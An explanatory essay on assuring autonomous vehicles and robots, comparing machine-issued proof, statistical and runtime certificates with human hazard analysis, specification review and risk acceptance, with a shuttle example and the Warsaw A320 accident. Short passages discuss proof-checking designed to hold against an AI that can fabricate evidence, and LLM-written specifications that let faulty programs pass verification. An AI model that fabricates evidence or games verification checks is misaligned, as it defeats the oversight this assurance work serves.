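# Human judgement and machine-issued safety certificates in the assurance of autonomous systems

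## What machine-issued certificates and human assurance each consist of

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People have done most of this work for autonomous systems, which are vehicles, aircraft and robots that decide and act without a person supervising each move. Engineers list what could go wrong, run tests and write up the evidence, and an authority then decides whether the system may operate. Software has begun to do parts of this work. A program can search for a mathematical proof that a vehicle's controller never reaches a forbidden state, compute a bound on the failure rate from test results, or check during a journey that the conditions for safe operation still hold. Each of these can produce a machine-issued certificate, which is a statement by software that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions,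 together with evidence that others can check. The specification defines precisely what behaviour counts as safe.

Researchers disagree about whether machine-issued safety certificates can replace human judgement or only add to it. They disagree partly because the terms "certificate", "certification" and "assurance" sound alike but mean different things.

### Assurance and certification

According to Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide from the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, assurance provides a structured body of evidence from which a decision maker can judge how much confidence a system deserves, but it gives no guarantee. Some of the evidence concerns how the developers worked, and some concerns how the finished product behaves. How much evidence is enough depends on the risk and on the exposure to it, so a fleet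 of thousands running for years needs more than a handful of vehicles on a short trial.

Engineers arrange this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. They call it a safety case when it covers only safety. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) repeats a 1995 definition, under which the evidence must provide "a convincing and valid argument that a system is adequately dependable" for one application in one environment. Software can sometimes test whether the argument is valid, but whether it is convincing depends on a reader.

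Certification is a narrower concept, defined in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) as an independent body's determination of whether a system complies with the regulations. The paper describes this as "a legal, rather than scientific, assessment". The body usually relies on standards, in which panels of experts explain how to show compliance. According to *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, certification means that a system may be legally considered "safe enough" and the risk of deploying it acceptable, but does not guarantee that the system is safe.

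A machine-issued certificate is one piece of evidence that an authority may weigh when deciding whether to certify a system. Even a certificate backed by a good proof is not itself certification, and an authority can certify a system on tests and documents alone. It is also hard to turn legal rules into something a machine can certify. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues judged that nobody could yet turn the written standards into formal specifications for tools to check, and that most standards barely covered autonomy or uncertainty.

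Dstl also distinguishes verification, which is checking that the developers built the system correctly, from validation, which is checking that it was the right system to build. Machine-issued certificates are products of verification, so issuing one does not involve checking the specification itself.

### A shuttle that must stop for pedestrians

Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle through its centre. The shuttle travels at 8 metres per second, about 29 kilometres per hour. Its brakes act half a second after the software commands a stop, and it then slows at 4 metres per second squared. Its sensors and the software behind them detect pedestrians reliably up to 15 metres away. The shuttle is required to stop for pedestrians, and the developer would like a certificate that it does.

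The example is invented and its numbers are round, but a real certificate would rely on similar numbers, each of which is a claim about something physical. The braking figure depends on tyres and road surface, the half-second on how busy the onboard computer is, and the 15 metres on light, weather and what the pedestrian is wearing. The word "reliably" stands for a probability that nobody has yet stated.

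### The form of a certificate

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The tool answers yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that shows how the property fails, and with some tools a "yes" comes with a proof or certificate. Two further items are worth writing out separately, the assumptions and the checker. The general form is then:

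*If checker C accepts the certificate, then, provided that assumptions A hold, system S in environment model E meets specification P.*

In symbols, if C accepts, we can infer A ⟹ (S ∥ E ⊨ P), where ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies".

| Letter | What it stands for | In the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| S | Model of the system | Speed, brake delay, braking rate, the rule for when to stop |
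| E | Model of the environment | The street, and how pedestrians may move in it |
| A | Assumptions taken as true without proof | Maintained brakes, adequate grip, detection to 15 m |
| P | Specification | The shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian |
| C | Checker | The program that accepts or rejects the certificate |

Machine-issued certificates are appealing because the checker is separate from the program that found the certificate. Computer scientists first worked out this idea for ordinary algorithms. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a certifying algorithm as one that returns a "witness" with each answer. A simple checker accepts the answer only if the witness proves it correct. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on a flat page with no two lines crossing.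 The program returns a description of such a layout if one exists, and otherwise returns a piece of the network that makes one impossible. The user need not trust the program, because a wrong answer is accepted only if the checker also fails to catch it.

The input to the flat-network program is the whole problem, whereas S and E are descriptions that somebody made of a vehicle and a street. The checker works on those descriptions, and each letter leaves some questions unanswered.

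**S** is a model of the vehicle and may not match it. *Sciduction* (2012) notes that building S can mean abstracting from code full of low-level detail, and a modern vehicle also contains parts that learned their behaviour from data. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car with a learned vision component. One can try to prove a property of the whole car, but it is unclear what one can assert about the vision network inside it. In the shuttle example, the model reduces that network to a single number, 15 metres. A software update also produces a different S, which the existing certificate may not cover.

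The street may not behave as **E** describes. People usually write environment models by hand, and *Sciduction* warns that an incorrect one can hide bugs. The 2018 paper by Fisher and colleagues goes further, saying that it is impossible to model the real world accurately in a finite way, so any abstraction is likely to be wrong somewhere. One partial remedy, suggested by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is to specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the proof to hold for every member of the set. The shuttle's model would then allow a pedestrian any movement up to some top speed instead of predicting where the pedestrian goes, but it would still be wrong about a pedestrian who moved faster.

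**A** leaves open whether the conditions hold today. If they fail, the certificate remains valid but provides no information about the vehicle. A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how quickly such doubt adds up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, a property proved for an hour, or 36,000 steps, holds in reality with a probability of at least about 96.5 per cent.

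A system can satisfy **P** without doing what anyone wanted. For example, a shuttle that never leaves the depot satisfies the **P** in the table. According to *Sciduction*, the question of when verification is finished often comes down to "have we written enough properties (and the right ones)?"

**C** leaves open whether the checker is correct and what follows when it rejects. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (2026) points out that verification is in general undecidable for systems with continuous states, which include anything that moves, so no procedure can settle every case. Its method therefore looks for conditions that are sufficient for the property and that a tool can check effectively. A safe system may still fail to get a certificate, so a missing certificate is a reason to keep looking but does not prove danger.

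### Four kinds of certificate

A **proof certificate** shows that S meets P in every case that E and A allow. For the shuttle, it might be a barrier function, a formula whose value separates the states the shuttle can reach from those in which it hits someone. The function is valid if a solver of the type described in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate Synthesis* (2023) can find no state that violates its conditions. The conclusion can also be a probability. The 2026 work on stochastic systems aims to certify the probability that a property holds, which it derives from a model of the random disturbances rather than from test drives.

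A **statistical certificate** is based on test data. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same operating domain, meaning the same places, speeds, weather and traffic. That "probably" is weak, because a vehicle with independent failures at exactly that rate would still complete a million miles without one about 37 per cent of the time. The bound at 95 per cent confidence is nearer three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, and the test data would then no longer represent the traffic the vehicle faces.

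The conditions of a **runtime certificate** are checked during operation, and the result permits, limits or stops the system. The 2018 paper by Fisher and colleagues describes a robot with a sensor that should report 20 times a second. When the robot detects that the rate has fallen to 10, it alerts an operator, adjusts its mission or relies on other sensors. The paper calls this "self-certification". The idea is sensible but the name is misleading, because the robot only checks whether it is still within the bounds under which people certified it and does not certify itself in the legal sense. The paper also mentions a harder failure, in which a sensor reports on time but gives wrong readings.

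**Machine-generated assurance arguments** are assurance cases written wholly or largely by software. Bloomfield describes one such tool, the Synthesis Assistant, which assembles claims, arguments and evidence from reusable theories and adds possible objections. Software can check these arguments for structural flaws, such as evidence that isn't linked to any claim, but it can't determine whether the evidence really supports the claim it is linked to. Bloomfield also warns of language-model arguments that are plausible but wrong and hard for a reviewer to fault, and of coherent arguments that no longer reflect how the system operates. This fourth product therefore only loosely qualifies as a certificate, and it deserves the least trust of the four on its own.

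The other three differ in strength as well. Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of verification from 0 to 10. They put ad hoc testing at level 1 and a standard set of tests at level 2. Level 9 includes both a sound bound on the probability of failure and a proof that failure is impossible within the model. A concise proof that people can read and check themselves is level 10. The ranking measures how firmly the conclusion follows from the model, so if the model describes that town's streets inaccurately, a thousand hours of ordinary driving there might be worth more than a level 9 proof.

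### What people do in assurance

People do much of their work before a certificate is issued or afterwards. They have to find the hazards, for example. E includes a child running into the road after a ball only if an engineer thought of the child, or of a class of movements broad enough to include one. Fisher and colleagues (2018) write that current approaches to certification often assume that the hazards form a finite list, that engineers can identify them beforehand, and that the list will not change over the life of the system. They doubt that these assumptions hold for complex autonomous systems. If the assumptions do not hold, the search for hazards has no natural end, and people must decide when to stop.

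Assessors must also judge whether the evidence bears on the claim. If the developer's report gives the shuttle's detection range as 15 metres, a competent assessor will ask how many of the pedestrians in the test were children, how many used wheelchairs, and whether anyone tested at dusk. Other problems are less obvious. Dstl warns that badly formed test data can give too much confidence or too little, and that the computer in the finished vehicle often differs from the one on which the developers trained the software, for instance by storing numbers less precisely. The assessor therefore has to check that the test ran on the right computer.

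Human assurance also involves challenging the argument. Good assessors look for what practitioners call "defeaters", which are reasons that, if they hold, break a step in the argument. Dstl advises assessors to try hard to make the system misbehave, and to suspect a search that turns up no negative evidence at all. A solver can help by searching for counterexamples, but it searches only within E. If the model contains no lamp posts, the solver can find the pedestrian who walks at an awkward angle but will miss the fallen lamp post.

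Finally, somebody accepts the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safety measures. In aviation, catastrophic failures must typically occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The 2018 paper cites this figure and raises the question of how anyone could demonstrate it over a system's lifetime. No checker could have derived the figure, because it depends on how much risk a society will accept in exchange for flying. For a shuttle in a town centre, the town should have as much say as the developer in setting the equivalent figure.

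### Replace or complement: the positions

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, make the boldest case for a small human role. They write about controlling artificial general intelligence, though their argument applies to any machine that can carry a proof. They grant that it is unrealistic for people to understand proofs about very complicated systems, but argue that people need to understand only the specification and the program that verifies the proof. Proofs are hard to find, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but easy to check. The verifier for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of code. AI may therefore write the software and its proof, but not the proof-checker. Humans keep control of the specification, and AI helps ensure that it is complete. The argument assumes a clever opponent, who can manufacture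 evidence and manipulate beliefs but cannot prove a falsehood.

This is a strong argument for pure software, but it leaves a gap for a shuttle. Closing the gap requires provably valid sensors and a way to bound the error from treating a physical device as a computation, both of which the paper lists as research challenges. Until researchers meet those challenges, a person who understands the specification and the 300 lines has no reason to believe the 15-metre figure.

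Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, repeat the claim about simple verifier code but also ask for a quantitative guarantee that a system satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. They say collective deliberation should ideally set the risk criteria. For autonomous vehicles, they add runtime monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over if they do not. Critics may object that the world is too complicated to model, but they reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This reply is fair but limited, because stating an assumption does not make it true. Stating it does give regulators and the public something specific to challenge, which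 Dalrymple and colleagues count among the main benefits.

Tegmark and Omohundro had named writing verifiable code and finding proofs as the two really hard steps, but by 2026 the emphasis had moved to specifications. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme thesis of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), starts from AI agents that already produce software far faster than anyone can verify it, and plans for proof at a similar scale. Ammann argues that as this happens, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must understand and audit these. The thesis foresees AI working in domains where people now oversee every step, so certificates would replace some human work. People would still do the audit and choose how much risk is acceptable, and Ammann wants the affected public to have a say in that choice. An outside party such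 as a regulator also needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system it is assessing. This is a research plan, which the thesis describes as a set of bets.

Bloomfield asks the most of people. Generalising a principle of British nuclear regulation, Bloomfield argues that decision makers must themselves understand the relevant risks well enough to make a valid decision and accept responsibility for it. Bloomfield agrees that a proof of the software would greatly change our confidence, but says it would still leave doubts about whether the models apply, the proved properties were well formulated, and the tools worked. Bloomfield worries more that automation will produce coherent documents faster than anyone comes to understand them, and proposes that decision makers record what they understand and why it is enough. The supporting evidence is limited. Bloomfield calls the work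 preliminary, and draws the evidence for "epistemic debt", where output works but its users do not fully understand it, from studies of programming. The paper reports no trial showing that people who meet its standard approve safer systems.

Tegmark and Omohundro are partly answering a different question from Bloomfield. Given the model, a small checker can settle whether a system will obey its specification, but not whether this shuttle should run in this town or who is responsible if it hurts someone. The operator could accept everything said about the 300 lines and still not know how the sensors perform on a wet November evening. But the two sides also disagree about how much of what matters for safety people can write down. If nearly all of it fits into E, A and P, then auditing those three comes close to understanding the risk, and Ammann and Bloomfield are asking for much the same thing.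 If the hazard that eventually hurts someone is one nobody wrote down, even a careful audit of the written assumptions could miss it.

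## Deciding what the machine is to certify

Before software can certify that the shuttle stops for pedestrians, somebody has to work out what "stops for pedestrians" should mean on a particular street. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give a procedure for this in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The University of York, where they are based, first issued the guidance in 2022. The first four of SACE's eight stages lead from a description of the place to a set of safety requirements. Developers usually repeat these stages, because design work tends to reveal hazards that nobody saw at the start.

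*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), an overview from the same university, explains why autonomy makes this harder. A person driving from York to London fills in the details on the way. In a driverless vehicle, the machine has to decide those details, and people have often only partly stated its objectives.

### From a street to a list of hazards

Developers begin by describing the operating domain, and a coarse description can leave out important differences. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the description needs to distinguish children from adults because they differ in ways that affect safety. For an office robot, "wall" is too coarse because some sensors cannot detect a translucent one. But each added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, and ten features with three values each give 59,049.

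Software can generate these combinations and compare the description with recordings from vehicles in service to find situations that the description omits. A language model might suggest distinctions to add. But someone who knows the town is more likely to know that a school lets out onto the route at three o'clock, or that wheelchair users take to the road where the pavement narrows. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street in detail, so they recommend review by a range of experienced people, with simulations to help the reviewers understand what they are reviewing.

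To find hazards, developers break each scenario into steps and mark the points at which the vehicle makes a decision. At each point they compare the real state of the world with what the software has registered, and work out what would follow from each option. For the shuttle, part of the result might look like this:

| Pedestrian in the path | Software reports a pedestrian | Shuttle's action | Outcome |
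|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brakes | Safe, if there is room to stop |
| Yes | Yes | Continues | Collision |
| Yes | No | Continues | Collision |
| No | Yes | Brakes | Standing passengers may fall, or a cyclist behind may hit the shuttle |
| No | No | Continues | Safe |

The needless stop is easy to overlook. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a car waits at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there and another car may hit it from behind. Software can fill in every column except the last, and it can simulate some of the outcomes. People still have to judge how bad each outcome is and for whom. An indoor robot that would bruise an adult, for instance, could break a small child's bones.

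Developers then write each hazard in a fixed form that gives the vehicle's activity, the state of its surroundings and its decision. For example, the shuttle is following its route, a pedestrian is in its path, and the shuttle keeps its speed. The form leaves out what the software had registered, because that is only a possible cause of the failure. Leaving it out prevents a serious mistake at the next step.

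### From hazards to a formula

The procedure now needs a definition of "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues take this definition as an input, and their guidance does not cover the legal and ethical work of arriving at it. Suppose for now that the town wants no collisions with pedestrians.

Developers can write the requirements in sentence templates, such as "When [trigger], the [system] shall [response]". A template removes grammatical ambiguity, but the project also needs a dictionary to settle whether, for example, "pedestrian" includes a child on a scooter. Software can check that each sentence fits its template and that each hazard has a requirement linked to it. People have to judge whether the requirement would deal with the hazard, and Hawkins and colleagues recommend getting independent views from several stakeholders, including the system's operators.

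A first attempt for the shuttle might be: "When the shuttle detects a pedestrian, the shuttle shall stop before reaching them." Engineers often formalise sentences like this in linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time. In this notation G means "at every moment" and → means "if … then", so the requirement becomes:

*G (pedestrian detected → shuttle stops in time)*

A shuttle that detects nobody satisfies this formula. The condition on the left is never true, so the formula never requires a stop, and a checker would correctly accept a proof that the shuttle satisfies it. The mistake was to base the requirement on what the software reports rather than on whether a pedestrian is present. The fixed form for hazards guards against this mistake.

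**The first repair** puts the pedestrian back:

*G (pedestrian in the path → shuttle stops in time)*

The blind shuttle now fails. But the control software receives only sensor reports, so nobody can prove the new formula without an assumption that connects the reports to real pedestrians. The shuttle's own numbers show what that assumption has to be. At speed v, with a delay τ before the brakes act and a braking rate b, the stopping distance is

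*d = vτ + v²/2b*

At 8 metres per second, the shuttle travels 4 metres during the half-second delay and another 8 while braking, so it needs 12 metres to stop. The sensors reach 15 metres, which leaves 3 metres, or 0.375 seconds, for detection. The new assumption is that the software detects every pedestrian in the path within 0.375 seconds of their being 15 metres away. Only physical tests can show whether real sensors are good enough for this.

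Suppose somebody steps out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead. The shuttle travels 4 of those metres before its brakes act, and hits the person at about 7.5 metres per second. No braking rule can satisfy the formula in this case, so a solver would report it as a counterexample. The developer could remove the counterexample by assuming that nobody steps out within 12 metres of the shuttle. The proof would then succeed, but the certificate would not cover anyone who did step out within that distance, such as a child running after a ball.

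**The second repair** adds a requirement on speed instead. If c is the distance to the nearest place from which an unseen pedestrian could enter the path, then the shuttle must always be able to stop within it:

*G (vτ + v²/2b ≤ c)*

With the van 5 metres ahead, this limits the shuttle to about 4.6 metres per second. The new assumption is that the shuttle has the correct value of c, which requires its software to recognise every van, hedge and doorway that could hide a person. The developers also have to assume a top speed at which people in plain view on the pavement might move into the road.

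Under the second repair, the formula makes the shuttle stop as it draws level with the van, because c falls to zero there. So a shuttle that must never hit anyone can never pass a parked van. A solver can expose this conflict but can't resolve it. The town will have to accept some chance that a person steps out too late, and choose a speed for passing parked vehicles on that basis.

Developers then divide the requirements among the vehicle's components. For example, they assign the limit of 0.375 seconds to the perception software. At each level, Hawkins and colleagues want developers to explain why the detailed requirements preserve the intent of the general one, and say that simply linking the two is not enough. If both levels are written formally, software can sometimes prove that the detailed requirements imply the general one. But such a proof covers only what people have made explicit,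 and some of the intent always remains implicit.

### The A320 at Warsaw

A reasonable condition can fail to match what its designers wanted, as an airliner accident shows. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw, and a pilot and a passenger died. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), which is available online in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996).

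Besides wheel brakes, the aircraft had spoilers and thrust reversers to slow it down on the ground. Spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both can be dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's logic kept them locked until it registered that the aircraft was on the ground. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each leg. The spoilers could deploy on the same condition, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

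The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed as the airline's manual advised. A commentary in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that the extra speed is a reserve against a sudden loss of lift, but if the loss never comes, the wings hold the aircraft up over the runway for longer. The crew also had a strong tailwind, and banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

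The spoilers and reversers stayed locked for those nine seconds because the left leg had not compressed "to the extent understood by the aircraft computer as the actual landing". The crew could not override the lock. Once the leg had compressed far enough, both devices began to work. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about four seconds more. The aircraft had 1,275 metres of wet runway left when its second leg touched down. It ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

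The commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, and the locks opened when their stated conditions were met, but the conditions themselves were flawed. The reversers had to stay shut in the air and be available on the ground. Requiring both legs to be compressed keeps the reversers shut in the air, because an aircraft with weight on both legs has landed, but it can also make them unavailable on the ground, where one leg may carry hardly any weight. A proof that the reversers never deploy unless both legs are compressed would have remained true throughout the accident.

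The specification was only partly to blame. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since they landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have gone around for another attempt. It added that design features limited the use of the brakes and that the operations manual said too little about longer landing distances. Still, the logic blocked the brakes after a poor landing, when pilots especially need them.

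### Testing a specification before proving anything

No proof tool would have caught the error in the shuttle's formula or in the A320's logic. Engineers therefore have to test the specification itself, which they can do in several ways before trying to prove anything against it.

Engineers can show domain experts what the specification allows. A solver can produce runs of the system that satisfy the formula and others that violate it, and a simulator can replay both. An experienced pilot who saw an A320 roll for nine seconds on one leg with its reversers locked would probably have objected. This is easy to say in hindsight, though, and the solver would have had to produce that run out of a vast number of others. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) suggest in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* that people without training in logic can also inspect a formula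 directly if a tool draws it as a timeline.

Another way to test the specification is to build deliberately faulty systems and check that it rejects them. For the shuttle, these might include one with dead sensors, one that detects adults but not children, and one whose brakes work at half strength. The first version of the formula accepts the shuttle with dead sensors, which reveals its error, and also accepts the one that cannot detect children. The method takes little effort because software can generate thousands of faulty systems, but it can miss kinds of faults that nobody thought to include.

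Tools can also look for requirements that a system meets trivially. An "if … then" requirement is trivially true when its condition never occurs, so the tool searches the model for a run in which the condition occurs. This check alone would have missed the shuttle's error. In a model with working sensors, the software reports pedestrians, so the requirement is not trivial. The flaw appears only when someone tries the formula on a shuttle with dead sensors.

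Finally, someone who has not seen the original requirement can translate the formula back into ordinary language, and someone else can compare the translation with the requirement. The shuttle's first formula would translate roughly as "whenever the software reports a pedestrian, the shuttle stops in time". A careful reader might well notice from the word "reports" that the formula does not cover pedestrians the software misses.

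Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, tested this method with language models in both roles. Their example of the problem is a program meant to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In their tool, one model describes the formal specification in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. The separation matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards finding sorting in the specification.

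Their benchmark contains 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text, in four formal languages. In some pairs the formal text is faithful to the requirement, and in the others one of the two has been altered so that they no longer match. All 182 defective examples in Dafny, a language for verified programs, still pass verification. The score averages the share of faithful pairs that the tool accepts and the share of defective pairs that it rejects. A single model shown both texts at once scored between 79.6 and 84.0 per cent, depending on the language, while the two-step method scored between 87.9 and 93.1 per cent.

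Part of that gain came from hints in the prompts, and the gap fell to between 4.2 and 6.0 points when the single model received the same hints. Most of the remaining advantage came from the two-step method accepting more of the faithful specifications. In Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, it rejected only 88.4 per cent of the defective ones, against 95.9 per cent for the single model with hints. That could be worse for a safety requirement, because a missed defect may go into service, while a false alarm takes up an engineer's afternoon. When the judge also saw the formal text, the gain almost disappeared with the strongest judge. The examples were textbook programs and competition mathematics, so the results do not show whether the method works on requirements for vehicles.

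### Specifications written by language models

If language models could translate requirements reliably, people could concentrate on hazards and risk. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models can produce useful drafts, but results varied widely with the task and with how researchers judged the output.

Newcomb and Ochoa asked six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to translate 15 requirements from real software documents into temporal logic. Each model made five attempts at each requirement, producing 450 formulas in total. The researchers judged the meaning of the formulas by hand, using reference translations and checklists of what a correct answer should contain. They concluded that performance was good enough to be practically significant and that models are becoming viable assistants for partly automated work. This is encouraging, but 15 requirements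 is a small sample. One of the measures also counts a requirement as solved if any of several attempts is correct, which helps only if somebody can identify the correct one.

The most informative experiment is by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro requirements in English, each with a C program meant to fulfil it, without saying whether the program was correct. The models had to write a formal specification of each requirement, and a tool then tried to prove that the program met the specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. For these, a faithful specification should make the proof fail, so a successful proof suggests that the specification is unfaithful.

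The three models wrote a specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the wrong programs (24.6, 26.0 and 24.3 per cent). Many of the other specifications had syntax errors or misstated the requirement, so the proof failed. A smaller group did more harm, because the proof succeeded and the tool accepted a wrong program. This happened for 33 of the 903 programs with GPT-5.5, 69 with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 83 with GPT-5.4-mini. In more than half of these cases the specification repeated the program's error, and in the rest it was too weak to expose it.

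Wang and colleagues obtained these figures indirectly, by running each specification against up to 40 test cases and classifying it by which runs it accepted. These classifications agreed only moderately with human analysis of 150 specifications. For GPT-5.5, the human analysts counted 15 of 50 specifications as correct, while the automatic method counted 7, largely because it left many complicated ones unclassified. So the true share for that model may be higher than a quarter. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores further.

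The results for correct programs suggest a difficulty that better models may not remove. Averaged over the three models, the proof succeeded for 22.7 per cent of specifications written from the program alone, 18.5 per cent of those written from the program and the requirement, and 9.3 per cent of those written from the requirement and a description of the program's inputs and outputs. A model that sees the program can copy its structure, which makes the proof easier, but it can also copy its mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried having the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement first. On wrong programs, this alone made almost no difference. Adding rounds of repair raised the share of matching specifications from 25.0 to 29.5 per cent overall, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the repairs than without them.

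Other studies use weaker measures of success. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), 25 open-weight models wrote 26 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. With the best prompting method, 8.6 per cent of runs passed an automatic model checker. No runs passed with the other three methods, partly because of missing modules and clashing directories, so those results are weak evidence of whether the models understood the task. A specification can also pass a model checker without matching what somebody wanted. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) measures faithfulness, counting a translation as faithful if it compiles and another language model scores it at least 9 out of 10. The scoring model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the translation.

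For the shuttle, people could sensibly write the main requirement from the hazard analysis and have a language model draft the formula and the technical detail that the proof needs. Someone who has not seen the control software should then check the draft with the tests described above. A language model could also help to sort the requirements beforehand. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model separates requirements that the formal model can express from those it cannot. The requirements it cannot express still need other evidence, and people may overlook them once the proofs start to arrive.

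### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

The shuttle cannot pass a parked van without some chance of hitting a person who steps out late, so somebody has to decide how large a chance is acceptable. That choice also determines who bears the harm. Driving slowly past parked vehicles protects pedestrians but makes the passengers' journey longer. Braking at the slightest doubt also protects pedestrians but causes more passengers to fall over. Pedestrians bear much of the risk, and many of them will never ride in the shuttle.

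An average can hide how unevenly harm is distributed. In an invented example, one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, and the shuttle fails to detect 1 in 200 wheelchair users and 1 in 20,000 other pedestrians. The overall rate is about 1 in 10,000, but a wheelchair user is a hundred times as likely as anyone else to go undetected. Hawkins and colleagues mention a proposal to judge vehicles in specific scenarios instead of on average, which should help to distribute the risk fairly. Software can calculate how each option would affect each group, provided someone has defined the groups.

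McDermid and colleagues describe a companion process to SACE in which developers argue that a system is socially acceptable in terms of benefits, harms, human autonomy and fairness. The result influences what counts as acceptably safe. This makes the trade-offs explicit, but a developer could write such an argument without consulting anybody who lives on the route.

Fairness is one reason to consult residents, since people who face a danger they did not choose should have a say in how large it is. Consulting them is also useful, because they know things about the street that belong in the definition of the operating domain, and they may object to a passing speed that seemed reasonable to people in an office.

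The main objection to consultation is that it is slow and its results are inconsistent. Two neighbouring towns might set different limits for the same shuttle, and the people who attend the meeting may not represent those at risk. People may also fail to agree on an answer. Hawkins and colleagues report that when the UK Law Commission asked the public how safe a self-driving car should be, none of the three standards it offered won a majority. The standards were as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, and safer than the average driver.

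This is a real difficulty, but the Law Commission's result is weak evidence that the public cannot decide. All three options compare the car with a human driver in general terms, and human drivers vary widely. Residents might find it easier to say how fast a shuttle should pass parked cars outside a school, especially if they could see the stopping distances and the delay to passengers at each speed. A national minimum would reduce inconsistency between towns, which could then set stricter limits for particular streets. The delay from consultation would also matter less if the town consulted people about the route and the limits, and not again for every software update. The developer would still have to show that each new version keeps to those limits, but a machine can do most of that work.

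## Producing a proof certificate and checking the tool behind it

Once the town and the developer have agreed on a formula, the developer needs a proof that the shuttle's braking software satisfies it. Software can now do much of the work of finding one. The town doesn't have to trust the proof-finding software, because a checker verifies the proof. It does have to trust the checker, the compiler, the hardware and the code around the proved part, and researchers have found serious faults in most of these.

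### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. With 10 options at each of 50 steps, a program searching for a proof would face 10⁵⁰ possible lists, while a checker would only have to confirm that the 50 steps in one list follow the rules. Good search programs avoid most of this search by guessing well, and a bad guess does no harm because the checker rejects it.

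In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference to let a computer safely run code from a stranger, an approach they called proof-carrying code. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The stranger supplies a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program itself what the proof must establish, since the stranger could otherwise attach a correct proof about some other program. If the proof passes, the program can run at full speed without further monitoring.

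Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried this on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside the core of an operating system. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was needed only once. In an online version of the paper, Lee (1996) reports that finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help, well over a thousand times as long as checking one. Sometimes the prover got stuck, and a programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic. If a checker accepts such a fact as an axiom, somebody has to make sure that it is true.

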